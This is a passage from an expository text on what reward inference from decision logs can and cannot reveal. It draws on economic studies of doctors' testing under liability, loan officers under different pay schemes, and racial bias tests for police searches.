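Suppose immunity raises the chance of an embolism at which doctors order a scan from 2% to 4%, and 1,000 of every 100,000 hospital patients fall between those thresholds. About 30 of them have an embolism. If 2.5% of those 30 (the rate cited earlier for small clots) die because nobody scans them, immunity causes less than one extra death per 100,000 patients. In the military data, about 470 of every 100,000 patients died within 90 days. A study of this size could not detect the difference, so it could not distinguish real harm to the patients who lost their scans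 from no harm.

Research on civilian hospitals suggests that what the law requires of doctors matters, as well as the threat of being sued. In a 2016 study, Frakes and Anupam Jena compared US states that had changed the legal standard of care. Quality appeared to improve where the law began to require better care, but they found no sign that it got worse after states capped the damages that patients could win. If that is right, some of liability's effect on a doctor's apparent values should stay in the inferred reward. Removing all of it would make the reward less faithful to patients in some cases, and neither study shows which ones.

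### Fear of hindsight

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, explain the fall in testing without any disagreement between doctor and patient over medical outcomes. Their doctor values those outcomes exactly as the patient does, but she also wants to avoid criticism in hindsight. She expects that once everyone knows what was wrong with him, somebody will compare what she did with what would have turned out best. That might be a court, a supervisor or the doctor herself. She can't fully prove what she knew at the time, so a reasonable decision may look like a blunder. The cost she anticipates is

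K × (best outcome available in hindsight − actual outcome),

where K is the intensity of the scrutiny.

Suppose a test costs c in resources and improves the patient's expected outcome by ΔI. Without scrutiny, the doctor orders it when ΔI > c. If she expects scrutiny, she orders it when (1 + K)ΔI > c, because a better outcome also narrows the gap she will have to justify. Immunity from lawsuits lowers K, so she orders fewer tests that cost more than they are worth to the patient. K may not fall to zero, because colleagues and superiors can still review her work.

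A threshold that rises from 2% to 4% under immunity fits both this account and the simpler one, in which a lawsuit is a separate cost to the doctor. If each scan costs 1, a doctor with a 4% threshold must value finding an embolism at 25, since 0.04 × 25 = 1, and a doctor with a 2% threshold must value it at 50. In the simpler account, the extra 25 comes from fear of a lawsuit. In Cheung and Wang's account, K falls from 1 to 0 under immunity, so the extra 25 comes from a doctor who can be sued counting the patient's own 25 twice.

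The two accounts give different thresholds for other illnesses. Suppose patients rarely sue over an illness, and a correct diagnosis of it is worth 10 scans. If lawsuits are a separate cost, they add almost nothing here and the threshold stays near 10%. If scrutiny doubles whatever is at stake for the patient, the threshold falls to 5%. Comparing several illnesses could therefore help to tell the two accounts apart, if K is about the same for all of them.

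Which decisions an analyst can trust also depends on the account. A separate fear of lawsuits could distort treatments as much as tests. In Cheung and Wang's model, scrutiny doesn't change which treatment the doctor picks from a given set of options, because the best outcome in hindsight is the same whichever one she picks. Her treatment choices therefore reflect only the patient's interests, so an analyst could learn the reward from them and ignore the test orders.

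Scrutiny can change which options a doctor is willing to consider. In one of their examples, an experimental treatment would raise the average outcome from 6 to 6.5. It does very well for one type of patient and badly for the other, so it also raises the average gap between the actual outcome and the best one in hindsight from 2 to 3.5. When K is above one third, the doctor prefers to rule the treatment out from the start. Her record then contains only the established treatments, and an analyst who assumes she considered all three will conclude that she thought the new one was worse for her patients.

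An analyst also can't infer how much scrutiny the doctor expects from her choices alone. Cheung and Wang prove that an analyst can measure K by combining those choices with her preferences over sets of options, such as whether she would rather have the experimental treatment available at all. Hospital records rarely include such preferences.

Cheung and Wang add no new data and present scrutiny as one explanation among others. But their model shows that legal immunity can change a doctor's testing even when she and her patient value medical outcomes identically. The doctor also wants to avoid scrutiny, and she tests less because immunity eases that concern.

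### What doctors do when fees change

The best-known natural experiment on payment began in 1997, when Medicare merged many of the regions it used to adjust doctors' fees for local costs. Fees rose in some places and fell in others for reasons that had little to do with local patients. In a 2014 study, the economists Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb found that a 2% rise in fees led on average to a 3% rise in the care that doctors provided. The response was much stronger for elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, than for less discretionary ones. The effects on patients' health appeared to be small, although the estimates were imprecise.

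At that rate, a fee rise of a little over 3% would increase care by about as much as immunity from lawsuits reduced it in military hospitals. The comparison is rough, because Medicare patients are mostly over 65 and the two studies measure care differently. Still, it suggests that modest changes in pay can affect doctors' decisions as much as all the liability that Frakes and Gruber measured.

In an inferred reward, a fee has the same effect as a smaller penalty for unnecessary treatment. If a surgeon's fee for cataract operations goes up, he will operate on some patients with slightly better sight than those he used to accept. An analyst who has the medical files but not the fees would conclude that the surgeon had begun to care more about mild cataracts.

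The size of this error depends on whether the doctor who makes the decision earns money from it. The emergency doctor who orders a scan gets no fee for it, and the Danish general practitioners in the antibiotics study earned nothing by prescribing. A surgeon who recommends an operation, however, may also be paid to perform it. Payment is therefore likely to distort some parts of a hospital's record far more than others.

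### The last patients of the day

Doctors make different choices when they are tired or hurried, and researchers can see this by comparing decisions made at different times of day. In a 2014 study, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues examined 21,867 primary care visits for respiratory infections, many of which antibiotics do not help. The odds that a doctor prescribed an antibiotic were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first.

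Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett found a similar pattern for opioids in 2019, using 678,319 appointments for pain. Doctors prescribed an opioid at 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and at 5.3% of the 19th to 21st. The rate also rose with delays, from 4.4% at appointments that began roughly on time to 5.2% at those that began at least an hour late. Prescriptions for milder painkillers and referrals to physiotherapy did not follow the same pattern, so the doctors weren't simply treating pain more actively as the day went on.

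Under the softmax rule, a change in odds converts directly into a change in reward. If the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rise by 26%, the value of prescribing, compared with not prescribing, rises by σ ln(1.26), or about 0.23σ. For opioids, the rise over the day is about 0.3σ. Taken literally, these figures would mean that doctors value antibiotics and opioids more in the afternoon. A program that didn't account for the time of day would infer one reward for the whole day, with some of the effect of fatigue averaged in.

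The meaning of the extra reward is less clear. Writing a prescription can be quicker than explaining to a patient why he doesn't need one, so the doctor may be putting a value on her own time. She may also be judging less well because she is tired, which is a loss of skill. The prescribing rates would look the same in both cases, but a hospital would respond to the first with longer appointments and to the second with shorter sessions.

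In a 2018 study, the economist David Chan estimated how much emergency doctors valued their leisure near the end of a shift. They accepted fewer patients as the end approached, and spent less time on those they did accept, at a higher cost to the hospital. Chan estimated that within an hour of when they normally finished work, the doctors were willing to use hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to protect their leisure. This is a revealed preference in the strict sense, and it has nothing to do with the patient. He could estimate it because he knew when each shift ended, which most medical datasets do not record.

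### Overruling an AI tool

AI tools that read scans add a new legal risk, because they can leave a record of a warning the doctor rejected. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI tool had also missed the bleed and 73% when the tool had flagged it and the radiologist had overruled the tool.

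These trials were imagined, and they measure how jurors judge doctors, not how doctors behave. But a radiologist who expects to face jurors like these has a reason to order a further test whenever the software raises an alarm, even if she is fairly sure the alarm is wrong. In Cheung and Wang's terms, the alarm makes the hindsight comparison easier to draw. Her record would then suggest that she trusts the tool, or greatly fears missing a bleed, when she is partly protecting herself from liability. If developers trained the next version on such records, it would learn to favour follow-up tests that doctors had ordered partly because the previous version raised the alarm.

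## Lending: whose losses the reward counts

An analyst could infer a lender's reward perfectly and still not know whether the loans are good for borrowers. How accurate the inferred reward is and whose interests it counts are different questions. They are easier to separate in lending than in medicine because most of a lender's gains and losses are sums of money, so the analyst can often work out what a purely self-interested lender would do and compare that with the lender's recorded decisions.

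### A loan that the lender is right to refuse

Suppose a lender gains 600 if a borrower repays and loses 5,400 if he defaults. At a default risk of p, it expects to gain 600(1 − p) − 5,400p, which is positive when p is below 600 / 6,000, or 10%. The lender therefore approves applicants with a risk of up to 10% and refuses the rest. From a log of these decisions, an analyst would correctly infer that the lender treats a default as nine times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid.

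The borrower can gain or lose too. Suppose he gains 1,000 from a loan he can repay and loses 2,000 from one he can't, through fees, a damaged credit record and the loss of whatever he bought with it.

| | If he repays | If he defaults | Highest default risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | +600 | −5,400 | 10% |
| Borrower | +1,000 | −2,000 | 33.3% |
| Both together | +1,600 | −7,400 | 17.8% |

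For an applicant with a 14% risk, the lender expects to lose 240 and the borrower expects to gain 580, a net gain of 340. A reward inferred from the lender's log gives no weight to this borrower's gain, or to the gain of any other applicant with a risk between 10% and 17.8%. A longer log or a better behavioural model would not change this, because the borrowers' gains never influenced the lender's decisions.

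The lender acted correctly by its own standards, since a business that lost 240 on every such loan would soon fail. Counting both sides equally is also a choice that needs defending. If the borrower's stakes count half as much as the lender's, the cut-off is 14.7%, and the right weight cannot be determined from approval records.

### The same files under three pay schemes

Employees make a lender's decisions, and their gains and losses differ from the lender's. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) measured the difference in an experiment with loan officers from Indian commercial banks. They gave the officers real applications for small-business loans that a large lender had already processed. In each session, an officer judged six files without knowing the mix: four loans that had performed, one that had defaulted and one application that the lender had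 refused. The main analysis covers 14,369 decisions by 206 officers.

The researchers randomly assigned each session one of three main pay schemes. The last column of the table gives the highest default risk an officer would accept if she cared only about her pay and could end a session owing money, though most officers could not.

| Pay scheme (rupees per file) | Approves, loan performs | Approves, loan defaults | Refuses | Cut-off that maximises pay |
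|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Penalty for defaults | 50 | −100 | 0 | 33% |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | Approve everyone |

Officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline scheme and about 8 percentage points more under volume pay. An officer who cared only about money would have approved every application under volume pay, but the officers still refused about a fifth. Cole and colleagues attribute this restraint to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. An analyst who knows how a lender pays its officers therefore knows only part of the officers' reward.

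The penalty for defaults lowered approvals by less than four percentage points overall, but by 11 points for the loans that had defaulted. Officers under this scheme read more of each file, even when they had to pay to see it. The penalty changed their skill as well as their approval threshold, so an analyst who assumed constant skill would misinterpret the drop in approvals.

Volume pay also changed the creditworthiness ratings that officers recorded, although these ratings had no effect on their pay. Officers on volume pay rated the same files as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results (the paper's introduction gives 0.3). They may have missed warning signs by reading less carefully, wanted to justify approvals they had already decided on, or persuaded themselves that the applicants were safer. An analyst who used the ratings to measure risk would wrongly attribute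 some of these officers' extra approvals to better applicants.

The timing of pay also affected how much information officers bought. When officers had to buy sections of the file, those facing the penalty bought about 1.2 more sections than officers on baseline pay if they were paid at once, but about 0.5 fewer if they were paid three months later. Loan officers may discount the future far more steeply than their bank does, and an analyst who uses the bank's discount factor to explain their choices will infer the wrong reward.

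### A bank that paid for volume

In *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (2018), Agarwal and Ben-David found that a pilot pay scheme at a large US bank produced similar behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2005, the bank cut the salaries of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division to 80% of their former level. It gave these officers a bonus based on the amount they lent, the number of loans and the speed of their decisions. Whether an officer moved to the new scheme depended on which of two old computer systems held their personnel records. Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups before and after the change, using more than 30,000 loan applications.

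The bank hoped that its officers would find new customers, but applications neither increased nor improved. The officers made 31% more loans from much the same pool, and the loans were 15% larger. About 17% of their loans exceeded what the applicant had asked for, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. Within a year, 5.2% of their loans had defaulted, compared with 4.2% in the other group.

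The approved applicants looked no riskier than before in the recorded data. But the officers had stopped giving weight to unfavourable *soft information*, such as doubts raised in an interview, that never entered the data in a usable form. A model that Agarwal and Ben-David fitted to the previous year's defaults no longer predicted which of the new loans would fail, especially among those larger than the applicant had requested. An analyst who relied on such a model would underestimate the risks the officers were accepting, and so misjudge how much they minded a default.

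When the risk-management division reported the extra defaults from the 2005 approvals in early 2006, the bank cancelled the pilot and went back to fixed salaries. The cancellation is better evidence of what the bank wanted than the loans are, but it doesn't appear in the loan log. An analyst who relied on the log and read the approvals as deliberate would infer that the bank liked large, quick loans and tolerated the extra defaults.

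### Examiners judged on the first few months

A bonus that penalises defaults can still lead employees to make decisions that don't serve the lender's interest. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that made small loans at annual interest rates of around 600%. Its examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number in default within the first few months. The company made most of its profit later, from customers who kept borrowing back up to their original limit over the next year or two. About 10% of examiners left each month, which probably made it impractical to pay them for long-run results.

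The company's branches assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation, matching immigrants with examiners of the same background. Lenient and strict examiners therefore saw similar people. Dobbie and colleagues could compare these examiners to estimate the profit from marginal applicants, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. Their data covered 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners.

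Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, who brought in £197. Marginal older applicants brought in £348 more than marginal younger applicants, who brought in £340. Examiners pursuing the company's profit would have approved more immigrants and older people until these gaps closed. The gaps between average borrowers were only £102 and £88, because averages include people whom every examiner would approve.

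An analyst who assumed that examiners sought long-run profit would conclude that they were prejudiced. Dobbie and colleagues argue that the bonus explains the gaps better. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, perhaps because they had less cash to absorb a bad month. Among marginal applicants, early default rates did not differ significantly between the groups, as expected if examiners were minimising early defaults. This test is weak, though, because the estimates are imprecise. Marginal older applicants were an estimated 14 percentage points less likely to default early than younger ones, but the data can't show whether that gap is real.

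The examiners' rankings of applicants provide stronger evidence. The second most lenient fifth of examiners had a refusal rate 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth. Dobbie and colleagues compared the results with those of a machine-learning rule that refused the same number of applicants.

| Effect of refusing 8.5 points more applicants | Examiners | Machine-learning rule |
|---|---|---|
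| Early default rate | Down 2.3 points | Down 4.8 points |
| Long-run profit per applicant | Down £29 | Up £38 |

The examiners achieved about half of the possible reduction in early defaults, but their decisions were worse for profit than refusing people at random would have been. Dobbie and colleagues in effect tested two candidate rewards against the same choices, and the examiners' bonus fitted those choices far better than their employer's profit did.

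A lender could correct this by approving applicants based on predicted long-run profit, which Dobbie and colleagues estimate would earn the company 21% more per applicant and remove the bias against immigrants and older people. But much of that profit is interest that customers pay on repeated borrowing at about 600% a year. Dobbie and colleagues did not estimate the effect on borrowers, and they note that the welfare effects of high-cost credit are largely unknown. The corrected reward would describe the company's interests more accurately, but it might be better or worse for borrowers.

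### Loans that the lender does not keep

Many lenders sell their loans, particularly US mortgages, soon after making them. The buyer then bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so the original lender has less reason to check applicants carefully. Dobbie and colleagues cite research by Keys and colleagues, which found that packaging subprime mortgages for sale to investors had this effect before the financial crisis.

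Buyers protect themselves by requiring the lender to make promises, known as representations and warranties, about each loan. If a promise turns out to be false, the buyer can make the lender take the loan back. Suppose a lender earns a fee of 200 for making and selling a loan, and loses 5,400 if the loan defaults and the buyer returns it. If buyers return 20% of defaulted loans, the lender expects to lose 0.2 × 5,400 = 1,080 per default, so it profits from applicants with a default risk of up to 200 / 1,080, or 18.5%. If buyers start returning half of defaulted loans, the cut-off falls to 7.4%. Judging by the log, the lender would seem to have become nearly three times as averse to default, although only the buyers' return rate had changed.

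*Representations and Warranties* concludes that, after the crisis, fear of having to buy loans back appears to have reduced lending to creditworthy borrowers. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Tight Underwriting Limiting GSE Repurchases* (2015) reports an Urban Institute analysis which found that lenders had tightened their requirements to limit buyback demands. Buybacks are now rare. The actuarial firm Milliman (2026) estimates that lenders will eventually have to buy back only 0.168% of recent mortgages sold to Fannie Mae, one of the two main US buyers. But lenders may be keeping the rate low by refusing doubtful applicants, so it does not show that they have stopped worrying about buybacks.

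The effect of legal risk is easier to measure in mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency. The FHA covers lenders' losses on default, so they can accept people like the applicant with a 14% risk. In the early 2010s, the Department of Justice sued many of the largest FHA lenders for alleged fraud in the insurance programme. Frame, Gerardi and colleagues (2025), in *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending*, report that the suits led to more than $5 billion in settlements, and that the banks involved and their peers abruptly left the FHA market. They compared areas that had relied on those banks to different degrees, and found that FHA lending fell by 20% in the areas that had relied on them heavily, with no improvement in underwriting standards or default rates.

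The loans that disappeared do not seem to have been unusually risky. If the banks had responded by screening out bad loans, defaults should have fallen. The suits may still have served taxpayers by recovering money and discouraging fraud. Zhao (2024), in *Litigation Risk and Low-Income Mortgage Lending*, reports that the low-income share of home-purchase loans fell from 11% in 2009 to 6% in 2017, and attributes most of the fall to large banks' withdrawal from FHA lending. According to Mortgage News Daily's *Many Larger Lenders Cut Back on FHA Lending*, the housing analysts Goodman and Parrott complained that lenders were refusing many of the higher-risk borrowers whom the FHA exists to serve. Once a bank has left the programme, its log contains no FHA applicants.

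Capital rules affect approvals by making loans cost the bank more. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, which usually costs more than deposits, and the required share is higher for loans that regulators class as riskier. If this adds 60 to the cost of the loan in the first example, the lender gains 540 on repayment and loses 5,460 on default, so its cut-off drops from 10% to 9%. An analyst who did not know about the rule would attribute the drop to greater caution.

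Fair-lending laws limit which facts a lender may use. In the British data, a machine-learning rule that used nationality, age and gender would have raised profit by £38 per applicant at the same refusal rate, while a rule that ignored them would have raised it by £33. A lender that obeys such a law gives up about £5 per applicant, and an analyst could mistake its obedience for a belief in equal treatment. Removing the law's effect from the inferred reward would bring the reward closer to the lender's own interest and further from what the law is meant to protect.

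### Applicants who leave no repayment record

Lending has the same problem of selective labels as bail, since nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender in the first example never lends to applicants whose risk it estimates at above 10%, so it can't discover that it has overestimated the risk of people it puts at 14%. An analyst who treats its estimates as correct will repeat the error.

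The gap also affects how researchers judge decisions. Cole and colleagues left the applications that the original lender had refused out of their profit figures, because those applications had no outcome. But when they counted correct decisions, they treated approving one of these applications as a mistake. An officer who spotted a good borrower whom the lender had wrongly refused would therefore be marked wrong. Cole and colleagues report that their results do not depend on how they classify these applications, but a program trained on the same definition would learn to repeat the original lender's refusals.

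At the British company, refused applicants also had less information in their files. Examiners recorded earnings and employment only when they thought they would probably approve the loan, so the log often lacks facts that might have shown a refusal was wrong. Dobbie and colleagues used applicants approved by lenient examiners to estimate what stricter examiners had missed. This method works for applicants whom at least some examiners would approve, but it provides no outcomes for those whom every examiner would refuse.

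Even a complete repayment record would cover only the lender's gains and losses. It would show that a borrower repaid, but not whether he skipped meals to do so or whether the loan saved his business. An analyst who wanted to include applicants' gains and losses would have to collect that data separately, for both those approved and those refused.

### Models trained on past lending

No published study appears to have used IRL to infer a reward from a lender's approvals. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) comes closest, but it uses ordinary reinforcement learning. It models the lender as an agent that chooses from a pool of applicants, and its designers supply the reward. The evidence about what lenders' choices imply therefore comes from economists.

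Developers can copy a lender's decisions without inferring a reward. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small language model to predict loan approvals and explain them to applicants in a polite, encouraging tone. If officers paid by loan volume made the approvals in its training data, such a model would learn to approve the loans that their bonuses encouraged. Its explanations would still refer to the applicant's finances, because the officers' pay is not in the loan file. Lenders seldom publish how they train their models, so the research literature is a poor guide to how common this practice is.

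Training a model on repayment instead of approvals avoids directly learning the officers' bonus incentives, but the target then counts only the lender's losses and omits the borrower's. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes earlier mortgage research in which machine learning improved predictions and expanded credit overall, yet could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. It also notes that a model can approve two groups at equal rates while requiring members of one to do much more to qualify. Neither approval logs nor repayment records include the burden of that extra effort on borrowers.

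A designer can instead represent the borrower's interests explicitly in the system. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) audits simulated loan decisions by teams of language models, in which a "Borrower Advocate" works alongside a credit analyst and a risk officer before a further review. The study tests for unfair treatment on 24,000 artificial cases, but does not measure whether the advocate makes borrowers better off. Someone would still have to decide how much the advocate's view should count, just as someone had to choose between cut-offs of 14.7% and 17.8%.

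## Policing: which goal the officers' choices fit

Police work has no measure of success as clear as a lender's profit. Officers who search cars may want to find as many drugs as possible, to discourage people from carrying them, or to get home on time. Economists who study police records usually assume one of these goals and then infer what else the officers' choices imply, most often whether officers are prejudiced. Their conclusions can change if they assume a different goal.

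### Equal success rates on Interstate 95

Between January 1995 and September 1996, 80% of the drivers whom Maryland state police searched on the I-95 highway were Black, compared with 18% of drivers on the road. The officers may have been prejudiced, or they may have searched whoever seemed most likely to carry drugs. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) proposed distinguishing these explanations by the *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband.

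In the model, an officer weighs the benefit of finding drugs against the burden of each search, while drivers decide whether to carry drugs according to how often police search people like them. Officers would concentrate on any kind of driver who carried more often than the rest until many of those drivers stopped, and more drivers would start carrying if officers ignored their kind. The process settles when every kind of driver carries at the same rate, at which a search is just worth making. An officer prejudiced against Black drivers acts as if searching them were less of a burden, so he keeps searching them after their hit rate has fallen below everyone else's.

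Search rates can still differ without prejudice. Suppose a driver who carries drugs gains 1 if police leave him alone and loses 9 if they search him. He is indifferent about carrying when police search 10% of drivers like him. If another kind of driver also gains 1 but loses only 4, police have to search 20% of that kind to make them indifferent. Both kinds then carry at the same rate, although police search one twice as often.

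The test needs only each driver's race and the result of each search, so the analyst doesn't have to know everything the officer saw. It also avoids the problem with averages that arose for scans and loans, because in this model every driver in a group is equally likely to be carrying contraband.

The data covered 1,590 searches on I-95 between January 1995 and January 1999. Knowles and colleagues found that police discovered drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the records were consistent with officers who maximised finds and were not prejudiced against Black drivers. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which by the same logic points to prejudice against them, though this figure comes from fewer than 100 searches. *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law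 Enforcement* (Persico and Todd, 2004) extended the model to officers who differ in their search costs and in how prejudiced they are. Persico and Todd found similar hit rates across racial groups in Wichita, Kansas, where Black people were 11.4% of the population and 21% of the drivers stopped.

The test assumes that unprejudiced officers want to maximise finds, so equal hit rates can't establish that this was their goal. The verdict also depends on what counts as a find. In the 2001 journal version of the Maryland study, the same searches suggest bias against white drivers if officers are assumed to care only about large hauls of drugs.

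*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) gives an example from Washington, DC. In 2023, police there found some kind of contraband on 19% of the Black pedestrians and 17% of the white pedestrians they frisked (patted down for weapons). They found a gun on 10% and 5%, respectively. The rates for all contraband suggest that officers require about the same level of suspicion for both groups, but the rates for guns alone suggest that they frisk white pedestrians on weaker suspicion.

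### Finding drugs or preventing crime

John Knowles later co-wrote an objection to his own test. *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles 2005) considers officers who want to reduce crime. A search that finds nothing can still serve that goal, because the risk of being searched discourages other drivers from carrying drugs. These officers should make each additional search where it deters the most people, and the hit rate doesn't reveal where that is.

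Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 drivers and police have time for 400 searches. If police search a share s of a group, the share of its drivers who carry drugs is:

- Group A: 0.40 − 0.8s + s²
- Group B: 0.36 − 1.2s + s²

With no searches at all, group A carries slightly more often. Group B responds more strongly to being searched.

| | Officers who maximise finds | Officers who minimise crime |
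|---|---|---|
| Share of group A searched | 30% | 10% |
| Share of group B searched | 10% | 30% |
| Hit rate in group A | 25% | 33% |
| Hit rate in group B | 25% | 9% |
| Successful searches | 100 | 60 |
| Drivers carrying drugs | 500 | 420 |

In the first column the hit rates are equal, so no officer can find more people carrying drugs by switching groups. But moving ten searches from group A to group B would lead about ten people in B to stop carrying and only about two in A to start. Officers who want less crime keep moving searches until the two effects are equal, as in the second column. There, 80 fewer people carry drugs and police catch 40 fewer carriers.

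Whether a police force's searches imply prejudice depends on the goal the analyst assumes. By the hit-rate test, the first force would appear unprejudiced and the second prejudiced, since the second searches group B three times as often although those searches succeed far less often. Yet the second force treats a crime by either group as equally bad. An analyst who assumed that the first force wanted to minimise crime would have to conclude that it considers a crime by group A five times as bad as one by group B.

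Dominitz and Knowles identify a case in which the analyst can still infer bias. Suppose the group that police search more would offend more than the other group at any given search rate, and also responds less to searches. Unprejudiced officers who wanted to minimise crime would not then leave that group with the lower hit rate, so a lower hit rate would indicate bias. Checking these conditions requires evidence on how drivers respond to searches, which a search log does not contain.

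There is also little outside evidence about officers' goals. Dominitz and Knowles note that a 2004 National Research Council report spent two large chapters on what determines police behaviour without explicitly considering what officers are trying to achieve. Reducing crime is closer to the purpose of policing, but departments are also held accountable for their arrest figures, which gives officers a reason to aim for successful searches.

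### Troopers who search twice as often

Both accounts assume that officers direct their searches towards some goal. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, examined how well they do so, using 5.0 million speeding stops by the Texas Highway Patrol between 2009 and 2015. Troopers searched the driver or car in about 1% of stops. The search rate was zero for troopers at the 10th percentile and 3% for those at the 90th.

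In Feigenberg and Miller's data, troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so their hit rates were about the same. The pattern held when they compared stops of the same driver by different troopers, and stops on either side of a boundary between patrol areas. If troopers searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who searched more should have lower hit rates, because they would also be searching less suspicious drivers. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers can pick out a broad class of suspicious drivers but can't tell who within it is more likely to be carrying contraband.

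Troopers searched 2.2% of the Black drivers they stopped and 0.8% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 33.0% and 36.5% of those searches (the hit rates), respectively. Feigenberg and Miller calculate that troopers could search all racial groups at the same rate and find more contraband with the same number of searches. Comparing hit rates can fail to reveal this. If troopers can't rank the drivers they consider suspicious, they can search one group three times as often as another with the same hit rate, and find no more contraband than if they had made the same number of searches at equal rates.

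The finding also limits what an analyst can infer about a trooper's values. The overall hit rate was 31%, so suppose every driver in the suspicious class has a 31% chance of carrying contraband. Searching such a driver is worthwhile if missing contraband is at least 0.69 / 0.31 = 2.2 times as bad as a needless search. A trooper whose ratio is higher should search the whole class, and one whose ratio is lower should search none of it. If a trooper searches a third of the class, either his ratio is almost exactly 2.2 or something not recorded in the log is limiting his searches. Feigenberg and Miller mention managers' preferences, colleagues' habits and staffing as reasons search rates differ between places.

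### The fall in stops in 2020

*Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Texas study. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 and protests spread across the United States, frisks of pedestrians fell by 39% in Chicago and 74% in Philadelphia. If officers can judge who is likely to be carrying something, they should drop their least promising frisks first, and the hit rate should rise.

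The share of pedestrian frisks that found a gun rose by 2.6 percentage points in Chicago, almost as much as the usual rate there, and by 1.3 points in Philadelphia, nearly three quarters of the usual rate. The eight estimates for the two cities cover guns and all contraband, for both pedestrians and vehicles. Seven were positive, but only three were statistically significant.

More people may also have been carrying guns, since shootings in Chicago rose by over 45%. Abrams and colleagues therefore looked at eight police districts where shootings had risen little. The gun hit rate for pedestrians rose by 4 points there too, though this estimate is imprecise. Together these results are reasonable evidence that officers had some ability to choose whom to search, at least in Chicago. In Philadelphia the hit rate rose so little compared with the fall in frisks that Abrams and colleagues describe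 police behaviour there as almost consistent with random searching.

Both studies can be right, because the main Texas result compares different troopers, whereas the 2020 study follows police forces, and many of the same officers, through a sudden change. If the troopers who search most are also the best at spotting contraband, their skill could hide diminishing returns to searching. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Feigenberg and Miller also compared the same troopers in places with different search rates and found a similar pattern.

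The setting probably matters more. Abrams and Goonetilleke note that an officer on a regular beat may know the people he stops, while a highway trooper may have only seconds to judge a stranger. A rough ability to sort people could then produce both results. Suppose a beat officer can tell strongly suspicious pedestrians, 10% of whom carry a gun, from mildly suspicious ones, 2% of whom do. If he frisks 20 strongly suspicious and 80 mildly suspicious pedestrians, he expects to find 3.6 guns, a hit rate of 3.6%. If he frisks only 20 of each, he expects 2.4 guns, a hit rate of 6%. Highway troopers who can recognise only one suspicious class will have the same hit rate however many people in it they search.

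Records from 16 large cities show a similar split between guns and other contraband. Abrams and Goonetilleke report that the average rate of pedestrian frisks fell by about 45% between 2019 and 2023, while the share of frisks that found a gun rose from 2.6% to 6.1%. The hit rate for all contraband, mostly drugs, changed little in many cities. US law allows a frisk only when an officer reasonably suspects that someone is armed, so officers may be selecting people for guns and finding drugs by chance. But gun ownership also rose during the pandemic, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase in gun finds came from better selection.

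When officers can choose whom to frisk, a fall in frisks suggests that their threshold for frisking someone has risen, but not that they care less about guns. Abrams and Goonetilleke think officers had more to lose personally from making a stop as public scrutiny of the police increased. An analyst who left scrutiny out of the reward would infer that officers had become less concerned about missing a gun.

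Neither study found much sign that searches deter people. In 2014 Texas sent many troopers to its border region, and stops and searches there rose sharply with little change in the hit rate. Abrams and colleagues found no short-term deterrent effect from stops and frisks either. If searches deter almost nobody, officers who want to reduce crime and officers who want to maximise finds should search much the same people, which weakens Dominitz and Knowles's objection. But weak deterrence would also undermine the original test, which assumes that drivers respond to searches in a way that evens out the carrying rates.

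### Estimating one officer's preferences

Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, comes close to IRL by estimating each officer's preferences separately from a log of his stops. In the model, an officer searches when he thinks the chance of contraband exceeds a threshold, and that threshold varies randomly from stop to stop, much as choices vary under the softmax rule. Shea finds the whole range of preferences that could have produced the officer's record, and counts him as biased only if none of them would have him treat white and minority drivers alike.

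Shea narrows the range by using circumstances that change which drivers an officer meets, such as the hour and day of the stop, and assuming that they don't change what the officer wants. Watching a doctor in a second environment relies on the same idea. Among the 50 Nashville officers who made the most searches, six failed the test for bias. A looser definition of bias might have identified more. But the method can't determine any officer's goal, because it assumes that all of them prefer to search guilty drivers and leave innocent ones alone.

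A change in the law can also alter the conditions officers face. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* found that police in Colorado and Washington state searched drivers of every race less often after those states legalised recreational marijuana. Officers still searched minority drivers on weaker suspicion than they did white drivers. Drug law therefore seems to explain some of the searches, but not all of the difference between groups.

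### Arrests near the end of a shift

The assumption that an officer wants the same thing at every hour is doubtful. *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector* (Chalfin and Gonçalves, 2023) studies patrol officers in Dallas, who have to process an arrest as soon as they make it. This usually takes several hours, so an arrest late in a shift means working overtime at one and a half times normal pay. Some observers suspect officers of making poor arrests late in a shift for the overtime pay, a practice known as "collars for dollars".

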